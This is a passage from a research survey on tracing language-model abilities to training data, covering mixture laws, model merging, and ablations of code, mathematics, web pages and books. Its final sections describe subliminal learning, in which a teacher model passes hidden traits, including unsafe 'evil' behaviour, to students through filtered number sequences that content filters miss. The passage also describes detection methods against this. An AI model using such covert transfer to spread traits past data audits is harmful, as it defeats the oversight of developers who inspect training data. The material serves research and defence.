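The shares add up to one, so one source's share can grow only if another's shrinks. In the linear regression, adding 5 to every $\omega_i$ and subtracting 5 from $\omega_0$ leaves every prediction unchanged. The exponential formula's predictions also stay the same if we add a constant $a$ to every $t_{ij}$ and divide $k_i$ by $e^a$. Ye and colleagues read a negative $t_{ij}$ as a sign that source $j$ lowers the loss, but the data can determine only the differences between these coefficients, not their signs.

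Mao and Du (2026), in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, use a form from the statistics of recipes and chemical blends. It drops the constant, so each coefficient $\beta_i$ is the predicted loss of a model trained on source $i$ alone. If a developer removes source $i$ and scales up the rest, the source's effect on the loss is

$$\tau_i = x_i\,(\beta_i - \bar\beta_{-i})$$

where $\bar\beta_{-i}$ is the average coefficient of the other sources, weighted by their shares. Suppose the coefficients in the earlier mixture are 3.0 for web text, 3.4 for code and 3.2 for books. Books then raise the loss by 0.04 compared with web text, lower it by 0.04 compared with code, and raise it by 0.02 compared with the scaled-up remainder. The sign of the effect depends on the replacement. The regression can't estimate the effect of shorter training at all, because every run used the same number of tokens.

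Mao and Du refitted the 512 RegMix runs with an added term $\beta_{ij}x_i x_j$ for each pair of sources. The lowest single-source coefficient belonged to a collection of Enron company emails. RegMix drew its mixtures according to the sizes of the sources, so this tiny source rarely had a large share, and its coefficient is an extrapolation to a corpus of only these emails. The low coefficient therefore doesn't show that Enron emails are the best training data.

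The pair terms clearly improved the fit. The four strongest paired web text with scientific papers, biomedical articles, legal opinions and code, and all four lowered the predicted loss. Mao and Du conclude that web text is valuable mainly because it complements other sources. Diminishing returns could produce much of the same pattern. If the loss contains a term $c\,w^2$, where $w$ is the share of web text, then because the other shares add up to $1-w$,

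$$c\,w^2 = c\,w - \sum_{j \neq \text{web}} c\,w\,x_j$$

When $c$ is positive, web text appears to interact helpfully with every other source, even if only its own share matters. RegMix's target was loss on web text, where diminishing returns are likely. Differences between the pair terms might still reflect real complementarity.

### Corrections since 2024

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, found that no earlier method consistently outperformed stratified sampling, which draws from the sources in fixed proportions. They traced this to inaccurate parameters in the law that each method assumes. *Aioli* re-estimates these parameters throughout training. Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *RegMix-D*, fit the regression to losses from throughout each small run, so the recommended mixture can change during training. Their method performed better with 128 small models than RegMix with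 512.

Other work added model size as a variable. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) predicts loss from the number of parameters, the number of tokens and the proportions together. It offers two formulas, and the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) notes that the simpler one still assumes that mixtures rank the same at every scale. This assumption may not hold because, according to *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026), sources compete for a model's limited capacity, so a source that crowds out others in a small model may do less harm in a large one. Mixtures chosen with that paper's formula gave lower test perplexity than those chosen by four earlier methods, including RegMix and the exponential law. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) tested its mixtures on models with up to 55 billion parameters,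 of which about 1.2 billion are active for each token.

The exponential law has worked well in practice. *Olmix* compared it with five alternatives on web text divided into 24 topics, but did not include the laws from later in 2026. A version without $k_i$ gave the best results. It needed about three runs per source, or 75 for the 24 topics, while LightGBM needed more than 118 to fit well. The best method depended on the number of runs, which may explain why earlier papers each favoured their own method.

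Most of these papers evaluate a formula by the mixture it selects, which is weak evidence about individual sources because very different coefficients can lead to similar mixtures. In *Olmix*, the mixture with the lowest predicted loss did worse in practice than one kept closer to the sources' natural proportions, so the fitted effects were not accurate enough to follow exactly.

### Merging models trained on separate sources

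Another shortcut is to train one model per source and average their parameters to approximate a model trained on several sources. In *Scalable Data Ablation Approximations for Language Models through Modular Training and Merging*, Na, Magnusson and colleagues (2024) started from a 130-million-parameter model already trained on 42 billion tokens. They trained separate copies of it, for 1 billion tokens each, on sections of an academic corpus divided by field and year.

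Training a model on each of the 8,128 possible pairs of the 128 sections would take about 81,000 GPU-hours, compared with about 640 for training one model per section. For 50 pairs that were trained jointly, perplexity on unrelated text had a correlation of 0.96 between the jointly trained models and those made by merging the separate section models. On held-out text from the training sources, the correlation was only 0.85, and averaging each separate model's score on its own section worked better than merging.

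As *MergeMix* (2026) points out, such studies tested which data to include but not in what proportions. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple Searching from Training*, extended merging to proportions by using each source's share $\alpha_i$ as its model's weight:

$$\theta_{\text{mix}} \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \theta_i$$

This assumes that training moves the parameters only slightly from the shared starting point, so that the changes from different sources add up. The merged model's loss can still reflect interactions between sources, because the loss isn't a linear function of the parameters.

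One study compared merged models with 96 models of 1.7 billion parameters, each trained on a different mixture for 50 billion tokens. Merging seven single-source models, trained on 210 billion tokens in total, gave an average rank correlation of 0.81 across general, coding and mathematics benchmarks. Using 112 small training runs with a similar total budget gave 0.53, and matching the merged models took about six times as many tokens. Merging was good at ruling out poor mixtures but much worse at choosing between good ones. Among the best quarter of mixtures, its correlation fell to 0.59, and on general benchmarks it was zero.

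Combining models' predictions does not require their parameters to be additive. *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (2025) approximates a model trained on a mixture by a weighted average of the probabilities from models trained on single sources. The justification assumes that the mixture-trained model is flexible enough to fit the whole mixture, so it ignores the competition for capacity described above.

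*Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024) makes exact removal possible by replacing the single model with an ensemble. It trains image generators on overlapping sets of sources, arranged so that dropping certain generators removes one source without completely removing any other. The number of generators grows only with the logarithm of the number of sources. But the method works only for a developer who deploys the ensemble, and it can't be used to explain an existing single model.

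### Do small models predict large ones?

The table compares tests of whether small models rank datasets or mixtures in the same order as larger ones.

| Study | Small model | Large model | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khaddaj and colleagues | 57 million parameters | 760 million | High correlation on most test sets |
| Magnusson and colleagues | 150 million | 1 billion | About 80% of pairs in the right order |
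| *Olmix* | 1 million | 1 billion | Rank correlation 0.73 |
| *Olmix* | 15 million or more | 1 billion | Rank correlation about 0.89 |
| Wang and colleagues, low learning rate | 125 million | 1 billion, tuned | Rank correlation above 0.95 |

In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models of different sizes on ten datasets, six of them from single sources such as Wikipedia, and compared their losses on six test sets. The 57-million-parameter models used 175 times less compute than the largest. Small models could be informative even when their accuracy was no better than guessing, because their losses still differed between datasets. Models with 40 million parameters, which used 370 times less compute than the largest, predicted the largest models' losses poorly on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two question-answering tests. The datasets were very different from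 one another, which makes their ranking easier to predict.

*DataDecide* is a harder test, with 25 datasets, 14 model sizes and three seeds. Its datasets form 300 pairs, so an accuracy of 80% means the small models got about 60 pairs wrong, compared with 150 for guessing. Results on the easier science questions in ARC were predictable with very little compute, but SocialIQA was difficult to predict at every size. On two mathematics benchmarks, the small models' predictions were little better than chance. On two coding benchmarks, measuring the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy raised the share of correct decisions from near chance to about 80%.

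Some failures come from run-to-run noise, which reached a standard deviation of 2 points even in the 1-billion-parameter models. Others occur because one dataset overtakes another as models grow. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight methods of fitting a trend over several sizes, and none did better than ranking the datasets at one size for the same compute, even though fitting a trend should help to predict such crossovers.

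A difference in model size explains the disagreement over million-parameter models. *Olmix* reports that the "1M" models in the public RegMix code have closer to 15 million parameters, a size that also worked well in its own tests. RegMix's success is therefore not good evidence for using models smaller than that.

Training settings can matter as much as size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that slightly raising the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, reversed the order of two versions of the same web corpus. For one step with learning rate $\eta$, the change in validation loss is approximately

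$$-\eta\,\nabla \ell_{\text{val}}^{\top}\nabla \ell + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla \ell^{\top} H_{\text{val}}\nabla \ell$$

where $\nabla\ell$ is the training gradient and $H_{\text{val}}$ is the Hessian of the validation loss. The first term measures how well the training and validation gradients align. The second depends on curvature and grows faster with the learning rate, so it can reverse a ranking. Wang and colleagues therefore trained their small models at a very low rate, which they give as either 30 or 300 times below the usual one. Across 23 datasets, the resulting ranking closely matched that of larger models whose settings they had tuned separately for each dataset.

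These agreement rates probably overstate how well small models can estimate the effect of one source. Most pairs of datasets in *DataDecide* differ in many ways, while Dolma with and without Reddit differ in a single source. The performance gap between the two versions of Dolma is likely to be smaller, so noise or a change of scale could more easily reverse it. Even when a small model ranks the two versions correctly, the ranking doesn't show how large the source's effect will be in the larger model.

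## What have code, mathematics, web pages and books been found to contribute?

Ablations on small models suggest that a moderate share of code in the training data slightly improves reasoning in ordinary language, but that code lowers factual recall when it replaces much of the text. Mathematics data greatly raises mathematics scores when developers add it late in training. Choosing web pages by topic and quality improves many benchmark scores, partly because developers choose the pages with those benchmarks in mind. The evidence on books is the weakest, and the most specific result comes from unlearning, which may exaggerate the importance of books.

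### Code

Early experiments that added or removed code often changed the amount of training too. This was true of the experiment by Longpre and colleagues mentioned earlier, where removing code made question answering worse in several subject areas, according to Petty and colleagues. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared 2.6-billion-parameter models trained with and without code. The model trained with code scored better on logical, legal and scientific reasoning, but by Petty and colleagues' count it trained on about 42 billion tokens and the other on 26.5 billion. Its better scores may therefore partly reflect 58% more training.

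In *To Code, or Not to Code?* (2025, first released in 2024), Aryabumi, Su and colleagues trained six models with 470 million parameters on 200 billion tokens each, varying the share of code from none to all. The rest was text from SlimPajama, a cleaned collection of web pages, books, scientific papers and Wikipedia. The table shows changes relative to the model trained without code. The reasoning score averages benchmarks such as sentence completion, and the knowledge score comes from two sets of factual questions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

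| Share of code | Reasoning in ordinary language | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | +3.4% | −3.4% |
| 75% | Still above the text-only model | −31% |
| 100% | −18.3% | −86% |

These are relative changes. If the text-only model averaged 50% on reasoning, a 3.4% gain would be only 1.7 points, and some of that could be run-to-run noise. The loss of factual knowledge at high shares of code is much too large to be explained by noise.

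The order of training also mattered. In a second experiment, in which each model trained on 400 billion tokens, one model used half code and half text for the first 200 billion tokens, then text with 10% code for the rest. It scored 8.2% higher than a text-only model on reasoning and 4.1% higher on world knowledge. A model that used half code throughout scored only 3.2% higher than the text-only model on reasoning and, judging by the paper's figures, about 15% lower on world knowledge. The gains that Aryabumi and colleagues emphasise therefore come from a particular schedule, in which about 30% of all tokens were code and most of the code came early.

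A third model was trained on code alone before moving to text. It did best on reasoning, scoring 8.8% above the text-only model, but it is unclear how much worse it did on world knowledge. Aryabumi and colleagues state that the model that began with half code beat it by 21% on world knowledge, but their comparisons with the model trained on half code throughout imply a gap of only about 4%.

Different kinds of code also had different effects, which a single figure for "code" would hide. Among models trained only on code, replacing 10% of the tokens with synthetic Python problems, whose solutions had passed formal checks, raised reasoning scores by 9% and coding scores by 44.9%. Replacing 20% with markup languages such as HTML raised reasoning scores by 2.8% but lowered coding scores by 15.7%. Material related to code, such as programmers' discussions and notebooks, raised reasoning scores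 by 6.3% but lowered coding scores by 9.4%. The coding tests used Python, which probably explains why only the Python problems improved both scores.

Petty and colleagues also found that code in the training data lowered accuracy on general knowledge, on inferring what a speaker implied, on identifying word parts with a shared meaning, and on turning active sentences into passive ones. Accuracy fell even when they added code without removing any text, so the loss of text cannot fully explain the harm.

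By contrast, code helped models translate sentences into a logical notation. On the harder examples in a simplified version of this task, the fitted trend predicted that accuracy would rise by about 15 points from no code to all code. The improvement seems to come from assigning the right roles to words rather than from writing valid notation, since the share of outputs with correctly matched parentheses hardly changed.

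Some of the harmful effects could be chance findings, because Petty and colleagues picked them out of the 204 tasks in BigBench. They therefore shuffled the code shares within each task to see how much the trends would vary by chance. For multiple-choice tasks with a fixed number of training tokens, the real trends varied significantly more than the shuffled ones. Their upper quartile was also significantly higher, but their average was not. These results support the claim that code greatly helps certain tasks, but they support less strongly the paper's conclusion that code helps on balance.

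### Mathematics

The most detailed recent experiments on mathematics data come from the development of the Olmo 3 models, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by "mid-training" on 100 billion tokens of more carefully chosen data. The final mid-training mixture is about 19% mathematics, 20% code and 8% traces of step-by-step reasoning.

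Ettinger and colleagues measured the trade-offs by comparing the final mixture with two others of the same size. One replaced mathematics, code and reasoning traces with more web text, question-answering data and instructions. The other replaced question-answering data and instructions with more of the remaining data. The table gives average benchmark scores.

| Mid-training mixture | Science, multiple choice | Other multiple choice | Written answers | Mathematics | Coding |
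|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mathematics, code or reasoning traces | 66.3 | 78.1 | 72.5 | 27.5 | 11.9 |
| No question-answering data or instructions | 62.5 | 69.6 | 65.9 | 60.8 | 35.6 |
| Final mixture | 66.4 | 77.4 | 73.1 | 57.3 | 31.2 |

When Ettinger and colleagues left out mathematics, code and reasoning traces together, the mathematics score fell by 29.8 points and the coding score by 19.3, but the others hardly changed. This is strong evidence that the three kinds of data together matter for mathematics and coding, but we can't tell from it how much of the mathematics score depended on mathematics data alone.

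They also tested individual sources in short runs. In the standard version, a partly trained model trains on 5 billion tokens from the source and 5 billion from the web while its learning rate falls, and is compared with a matching model trained on 10 billion web tokens. For the mathematics sources, they reported gains over the model from before the short run rather than over the matching model. The gains were 8 to 18.5 points on MATH, a set of difficult problems, and 13 to 38.2 points on GSM8K, the school mathematics test.

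Those figures probably overstate what the sources contributed. Lowering the learning rate usually improves a model whatever data it trains on, and a comparison run on web data alone would have let the researchers subtract that part of the gain. They also tried 25 candidate sources in 80 short runs and kept five. Sources that did well partly by luck were more likely to be kept, so their measured gains are probably somewhat too high.

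A smaller experiment did include a web-only comparison. Ettinger and colleagues added synthetic reasoning about mathematics and programming to a run of 5 billion tokens. Scores rose from 18.4 to 26.8 on GSM8K and from 7.9 to 19.5 on HumanEval, a Python coding test. The score on MMLU, the broad set of exam questions, fell from 55.2 to 53.7.

Most of this mathematics data was also synthetic, and some of it closely resembled the tests. For example, the researchers made one source, TinyMATH, by generating 100 new problems from each of the 7,500 examples in MATH's training set. TinyMATH's 13.2-point gain on MATH shows that training on similar problems helps, but it is weak evidence about how much ordinary mathematics websites contribute.

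### Web pages

Web pages made up 76% of Olmo 3's pretraining mixture. To decide which pages to use, Ettinger and colleagues chose the share of each of the 24 WebOrganizer topics by mixture regression, using models with 30 million parameters. The resulting mixture had a much larger share of pages on science, mathematics, technology and software development than the web does.

They then compared the chosen topic mixture with the natural one by training 1-billion-parameter models on about 100 billion tokens. They measured bits per byte, which is lower when a model gives the correct answer a higher probability. With the chosen mixture, it fell by 0.056 on average and by 0.209 on the most improved task. It rose on 13 of 54 tasks, but never by more than 0.035. They had used the regression to improve the average on this kind of task, so the result confirms that the method worked at a larger size,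 but not that science pages are better for every purpose.

"Quality" also depends on what developers want. Olmo 3's quality classifier was trained on examples of good text that included answers to instructions, explanations from a Reddit forum and conversations with chatbots, so pages that resembled helpful answers scored highly. Ettinger and colleagues found that when data was limited, repeating the best pages worked better than simply keeping all pages above a quality cut-off. When they built a 250-billion-token corpus from a trillion tokens, including several copies of the top 5% and single copies of other pages worked better than including one copy of the top quarter.

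The result of an earlier comparison also depended on the target. *OLMoE* (2024), named after an open model from the same series, reports that a mixture based on DCLM-Baseline, a filtered web corpus, clearly outperformed Dolma 1.7 on three benchmarks, especially MMLU. The paper attributes this to how the corpus's creators chose their filters, which was through ablations that targeted MMLU and other benchmarks.

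One Olmo 3 experiment comes closer to measuring the value of a group of websites. The researchers collected pages from scientific, educational and general sites, starting from lists of sites that people considered valuable, and kept only the top 2.83% of the pages by quality score. Compared with ordinary web text, these pages raised scores by about two points each on mathematics and on both groups of multiple-choice questions. The gain reflects both the choice of sites and the filter.

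### Books and reference text

Olmo 3's pretraining corpus has no separate collection of books, so little can be learned about books from its ablations. Its encyclopedic source, Wikipedia and Wikibooks, supplied only 0.04% of the tokens.

*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) provides indirect evidence about books under copyright. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues collected eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including code, research papers, government documents and wikis. The books in it are mostly old enough to be out of copyright or come from open-access publishers. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models called Comma on this collection, one on 1 trillion tokens and one on 2 trillion. Both performed about as well as the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2, which were trained with similar amounts of computation.

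A developer can therefore reach that level without a large collection of modern commercial books. But Kandpal and colleagues also left out most ordinary web pages and changed how they filtered and weighted the data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of books. Better processing could have made up for the loss of useful books, and adding commercial books to the same corpus might have improved the model further.

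More specific evidence comes from Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models*. They made Llama-2-7B unlearn each of 48 datasets separately and tested the results on 31 benchmarks. Their method alternates between two kinds of training:

1. Raise the model's loss on the chosen dataset by gradient ascent.
2. If the model gets worse at predicting other text, train it on a sample of that text until it recovers.
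3. Stop when the model predicts the chosen dataset as badly as the original model predicts the same text cut into short pieces and shuffled.

Books had the broadest effect. Unlearning them damaged 16 capabilities more than unlearning the average dataset did, compared with 14 each for GitHub code and Shell, a language for giving commands to a computer. Zhao and colleagues conclude that developers should include as much of this "high-impact" data as possible.

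The stopping rule makes that conclusion doubtful. A model never trained on books would still predict a novel much better than shuffled fragments of one, because it would have learned English from other text. Making the model predict books as badly as shuffled text therefore removes more than books contributed. The excess damage could be especially broad for books because their language so closely resembles other prose.

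Zhao and colleagues' own check shows that unlearning one subject can also worsen a model's predictions on others. After the model unlearned Wikipedia's mathematics articles, its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 5.6 to 28.1 on those articles. It nearly doubled on physics articles, which seems reasonable, since physics uses a lot of mathematics. But it also rose by 12% on history and 15% on psychology, subjects they describe as unaffected.

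The data is another weakness. Llama 2's training corpus is not public, so Zhao and colleagues used RedPajama, an open imitation of the first Llama's corpus. Matlin and colleagues point out in their study of social reasoning that such substitutes may differ from the model's actual training data. Zhao and colleagues also treated all books as one group, so their result does not distinguish novels from textbooks.

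### Comparing the three kinds of evidence

Influence scores are a third kind of evidence, alongside ablations and unlearning. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used EK-FAC to score 5 million pretraining documents of 512 tokens each for two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they used 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions involved simple arithmetic, the slope of a line or linear equations.

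Documents that influenced one slope calculation tended to influence others with different numbers. The same was true in three of the four combinations of model and task, while most factual questions depended on different documents. The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. The top documents almost never contained the answers to reasoning questions, even though many of the intermediate answers appeared elsewhere in the sample.

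Many influential documents explained or carried out the same kind of procedure that the question required. For the larger model, the 100 most influential documents for each of the 20 slope questions included some that showed how to calculate a slope in code or mathematical notation. Ruis and colleagues mostly found no such correlation in document influence for control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning, so similar wording alone does not explain the pattern.

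Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites that includes many about programming, was ten times as common among the top documents for reasoning as in the training data. Other code was about twice as common. Both were also over-represented among the documents with the most negative influence. This shows that code contains many documents with strong effects but, as with the worked examples in Lee and colleagues' experiment, it doesn't show whether the group as a whole helped.

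The main limitation is that Ruis and colleagues scored only 2.5 billion tokens, so they could have missed rare documents on which the models relied heavily. They consider this unlikely because the documents they did find were so relevant. In a later experiment, *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trained models on abstract, structured data before ordinary pretraining, which improved their later learning from text, code and mathematics. This supports the broader idea that models can learn procedures separately from facts, but it does not show that procedural web pages have the same effect.

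All three methods link code to mathematics. Petty and colleagues' models became better at arithmetic when code replaced text, Ruis and colleagues found code among the influential documents for questions about slopes, and Zhao and colleagues found that unlearning solutions to algorithm problems harmed mathematical reasoning. The three studies used different models and different kinds of code, so their agreement is more convincing. Wikipedia seems to have a narrower role, since it was prominent among the sources with high influence scores for factual answers, but unlearning it barely affected advanced mathematics.

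Different methods have given conflicting results on how code affects factual knowledge. Zhao and colleagues found that unlearning programming languages harmed performance on knowledge questions, while Aryabumi and colleagues found that models trained on more code had less factual knowledge. Both results could be right, because replacing code with text gives a model more chances to learn facts, whereas unlearning code provides only enough other text to repair some of the damage. Spillover from unlearning could also account for part of the difference.

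Zhao and colleagues also compared pairs of datasets by which capabilities suffered when the model unlearned each one. Unlearning economics, statistics or quantitative finance papers produced almost identical patterns of damage, with correlations above 0.95, so the researchers suggest that these papers can largely replace one another. But two sources can support the same ability without being interchangeable. Testing for substitution would require removing both together and checking whether the damage exceeded the sum of their separate effects.

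### Changes of scale, training stage and mixture

The conflict between coding and other abilities persisted in larger models. Aryabumi and colleagues repeated their 400-billion-token experiment with 2.8-billion-parameter models. Those that moved from code to mostly text still did 6–7% better on language tasks than the model trained on half code throughout, but 43–46% worse on coding, compared with 32–35% at the smaller size. The contrast between factual and reasoning questions in Ruis and colleagues' study was also stronger in the larger model.

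Aryabumi and colleagues and Petty and colleagues used different text and code, but both found that training on code reduced models' factual knowledge. However, the clearest measurements come from models with fewer than 500 million parameters. These models have limited capacity, so code may reduce factual knowledge less in a much larger model.

The effect of code seems to depend on what the model has already learned. Code lowered world knowledge when it replaced text from the start of training, but helped when it was added at the end. Aryabumi and colleagues trained a pretrained model on another 40 billion tokens of high-quality data. When 20% of this data was code, world knowledge rose by 10.1% and reasoning by 3.6%. Without code, world knowledge rose by 3.1% and reasoning did not improve.

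Olmo 3's mid-training did not reproduce this broad benefit, since leaving out code, mathematics and reasoning traces barely affected other abilities. This is probably because question-answering data and instructions replaced the omitted data and trained those abilities directly. Olmo 3 had also already been pretrained on about 400 billion tokens of code, so there was less to gain from adding more.

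The web topic shares that had worked in pretraining also gave no improvement over the natural shares when Ettinger and colleagues tried them in mid-training. By then they were using only the top 10% of pages by quality score, and this filter may already have removed many of the pages that the topic mixture was meant to avoid.

The form of a source can matter as much as its origin. *OLMoE* found no consistent gain from adding Reddit posts or FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions, to its pretraining mixture. For Olmo 3's mid-training, Ettinger and colleagues used a language model to rewrite Reddit discussions as multiple-choice questions. Compared with web text alone, adding 5 billion tokens of these questions raised the MMLU score from 55.6 to 58.8 but lowered the GSM8K score from 22.4 to 21.2. Adding FLAN at this stage also improved question answering. These results do not justify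 a general score for Reddit or FLAN, because the training stage differed between the two studies and the Reddit text had been rewritten to resemble MMLU.

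## Can behaviour be traced to synthetic data and the model that wrote it?

Researchers can trace some behaviours to the model that generated the training data, even when the text shows no sign of them. In the best-known experiments, models trained only on lists of numbers acquired a favourite animal from the model that wrote the lists. Given a finished model, other methods can often identify which model wrote its training data, but a match does not show which behaviours that data caused.

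### Generator, recipe and seed document

A synthetic text can belong to three groups at once: texts from the same generator, texts made with the same recipe (the prompt and any filters the developer applied) and texts rewritten from the same seed document. The multiple-choice questions that Ettinger and colleagues made from Reddit discussions, for example, can be grouped in all three ways.

The overlap makes credit hard to assign. Suppose a web page raises a benchmark score by 1 point and a rewritten version raises it by 3, with no further gain from using both. Without the page there would be no rewritten version, so the page's effect is 3 points. Without the generator the developer would still have the page, so the generator's effect is 2. The two effects add up to 5 points, although the total gain is 3.

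How much credit the original author can claim also depends on how the synthetic text was made. *BeyondWeb* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "source rephrasing", where the facts come mostly from the seed document, from a "generator-driven" approach, where a model writes new textbooks or stories about a given topic. In the generator-driven approach, the knowledge comes from the generator, and so indirectly from whoever wrote its training data.

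Maini and colleagues work for DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens, half web text and half synthetic text, and varied each unit separately. The table gives average accuracy on 14 benchmarks. The last row compares two separate experiments, both with 8-billion-parameter generators.

| What changed | Versions | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
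| Generator family | OLMo 2 7B, Phi-4, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B | 49.9, 49.5, 49.2, 48.9 |
| Generator size | Llama 3 with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters | 47.3, 48.8, 49.2 |
| Seed documents | High-quality pages, low-quality pages | 49.2, 48.6 |
| Recipe | Rephrasing, plain summary | 49.2, 46.7 |

Swapping one generator family for another changed accuracy by at most a point, some of which could be run-to-run noise. A model trained on the same web text twice, with no synthetic data, scored 45.5%, which is 3.4 to 4.4 points below the models trained with synthetic data. A generator's measured effect therefore depends on what replaces its data. Two generators whose data lead to similar benchmark scores may still pass on different biases or preferences.

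### Rephrased pages and invented textbooks

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models with 100 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model generated the synthetic text by rewriting web pages as polished prose or as questions and answers, or by writing textbook chapters from keywords. They replaced 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the web text with synthetic text, and tested shares as low as 0.5% in a finer search. They then measured the models' loss on ordinary English text from several domains.

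Training on rephrased web pages alone was no better than training on ordinary web pages. At the larger data budgets, however, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. The best share of text rephrased as polished prose was about 30% at every scale tested. Training on synthetic textbooks alone was clearly worse than training on web text. A mixture with 33% textbooks overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens, but one with 67% did not. For small models and data budgets, the best share of textbooks was often under 5%.

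The web text in these experiments was unfiltered, so some of the gain from rephrasing may come from cleaning up bad pages, which a filter could do with less computation. Rewrites by an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model worked better than those by a 3-billion-parameter one. A 70-billion-parameter version did no better than the 8-billion-parameter model, and its polished prose was consistently worse.

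Invented textbooks did better when Maini and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models on 180 billion tokens, 40% of them synthetic. Models trained with Cosmopedia, a collection of generated textbooks, blog posts and stories, averaged 58.6% accuracy on benchmarks, compared with 58.4% for web pages rephrased as questions and answers and 56.6% for web text alone. The different measure may explain the disagreement, since textbooks resemble exam questions more than they resemble ordinary prose. Maini and colleagues' own synthetic data reached 63.7%, but it used both different seed documents and a different recipe, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

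### A preference passed on through numbers

Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered that it can pass on traits that never appear in the text, an effect they named subliminal learning. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, describe the main experiment:

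1. Give a model a system prompt (standing instructions) telling it that it loves owls. This is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue sequences of numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything else.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, without the system prompt, on the remaining sequences.
4. Ask this student about its favourite animal. It names owls far more often than before.

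Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about this, which Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*: one small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. A simplified version shows why the shared starting model matters. Let both start from parameters $\theta_0$, and let the teacher's trait correspond to a small shift $\delta$. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs on some input, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. One step that reduces the squared difference, with learning rate $\eta$, moves the student by

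$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, J^\top J\,\delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta^\top \Delta\theta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's shift, whatever the input is about. If the student starts from a different model, most of the difference in outputs is unrelated to the trait, and the guarantee no longer holds. The argument covers a single step towards the teacher's full outputs, whereas real students take many steps on sampled numbers. It also doesn't show that the student will acquire the owl preference in particular.

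Blank and colleagues found a more specific mechanism, in which the teacher's system prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed vector added to the model's internal activations. The vector makes the teacher favour an animal and also slightly changes which numbers it produces. A student that learns to reproduce the numbers learns a similar vector, which then affects its answers about animals. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference transferred. Undoing the student's shift along its learned vector removed over half of the preference.

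### Why reading the data misses the cause

A content filter that looks for text about owls will find none in these sequences. Examining how a model processes the data doesn't help much either. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) compared a model's activations on 512 sequences from a steered teacher with those on 512 ordinary ones and found no sign of the animal. The gradients did align with the hidden vector, but an auditor would need to know the vector already to recognise the alignment.

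Gradient-based attribution does not depend on what a text is about, so it might succeed where reading fails. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues tested this on three models and three animals per model in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026). They ranked the data by attribution score, trained one student on the top tenth and another on the bottom tenth, and compared how often each named the animal. With EK-FAC scores for single tokens, the difference was between 0.25 and 1.30 times the effect of training on the full dataset. With scores for whole sequences, it was indistinguishable from zero in three of the nine cases. The sequence scores were averages of token scores, and the signal seems to lie in a small share of the tokens, so averaging probably diluted it, as described earlier for documents.

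Comparing generators gives a much clearer result. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, compared a teacher with an induced trait to a matching teacher without it. Both received the same prompts and filters, so a difference between their students measures the effect of the generator's trait. With 1,000 examples, the intended animal stood out above all the alternatives in only 2 of 16 cases. With 40,000, it did so in 14. The effect also grew with the number of different examples when the total number of training rows stayed at 60,000, so more training alone does not explain the increase.

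The same design detected a more worrying trait in students of a teacher with an "evil" system prompt. They gave unsafe answers 10.7% of the time after 10,000 examples and 33.7% after 40,000, compared with 2.0% for the control. A small pilot could therefore miss a problem that appears at full scale. It could also misidentify the problem. For example, students of a teacher that favoured tigers came to prefer lions.

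Such comparisons still require knowing which behaviour to measure. Egan and colleagues avoid this by fine-tuning the same model separately on several datasets from one teacher and looking for what the parameter changes have in common. They estimate the trait's direction as $S^{-1}\bar\Delta$, where $\bar\Delta$ is the average change and $S$ is the covariance of the changes across datasets. Suppose the changes along a skill's direction average 10 with a variance of 25, while those along the trait's direction average 1 with a variance of 0.01. If the two are uncorrelated, the skill gets a weight of 0.4 and the trait a weight of 100.

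In tests with animal preferences, exaggerating the estimated direction made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which revealed the trait. But the method returns a direction even when there is no hidden trait. The common change could also come from fine-tuning in general, so repeating the procedure with another generator would be a useful control.

### When the effect weakens or fails

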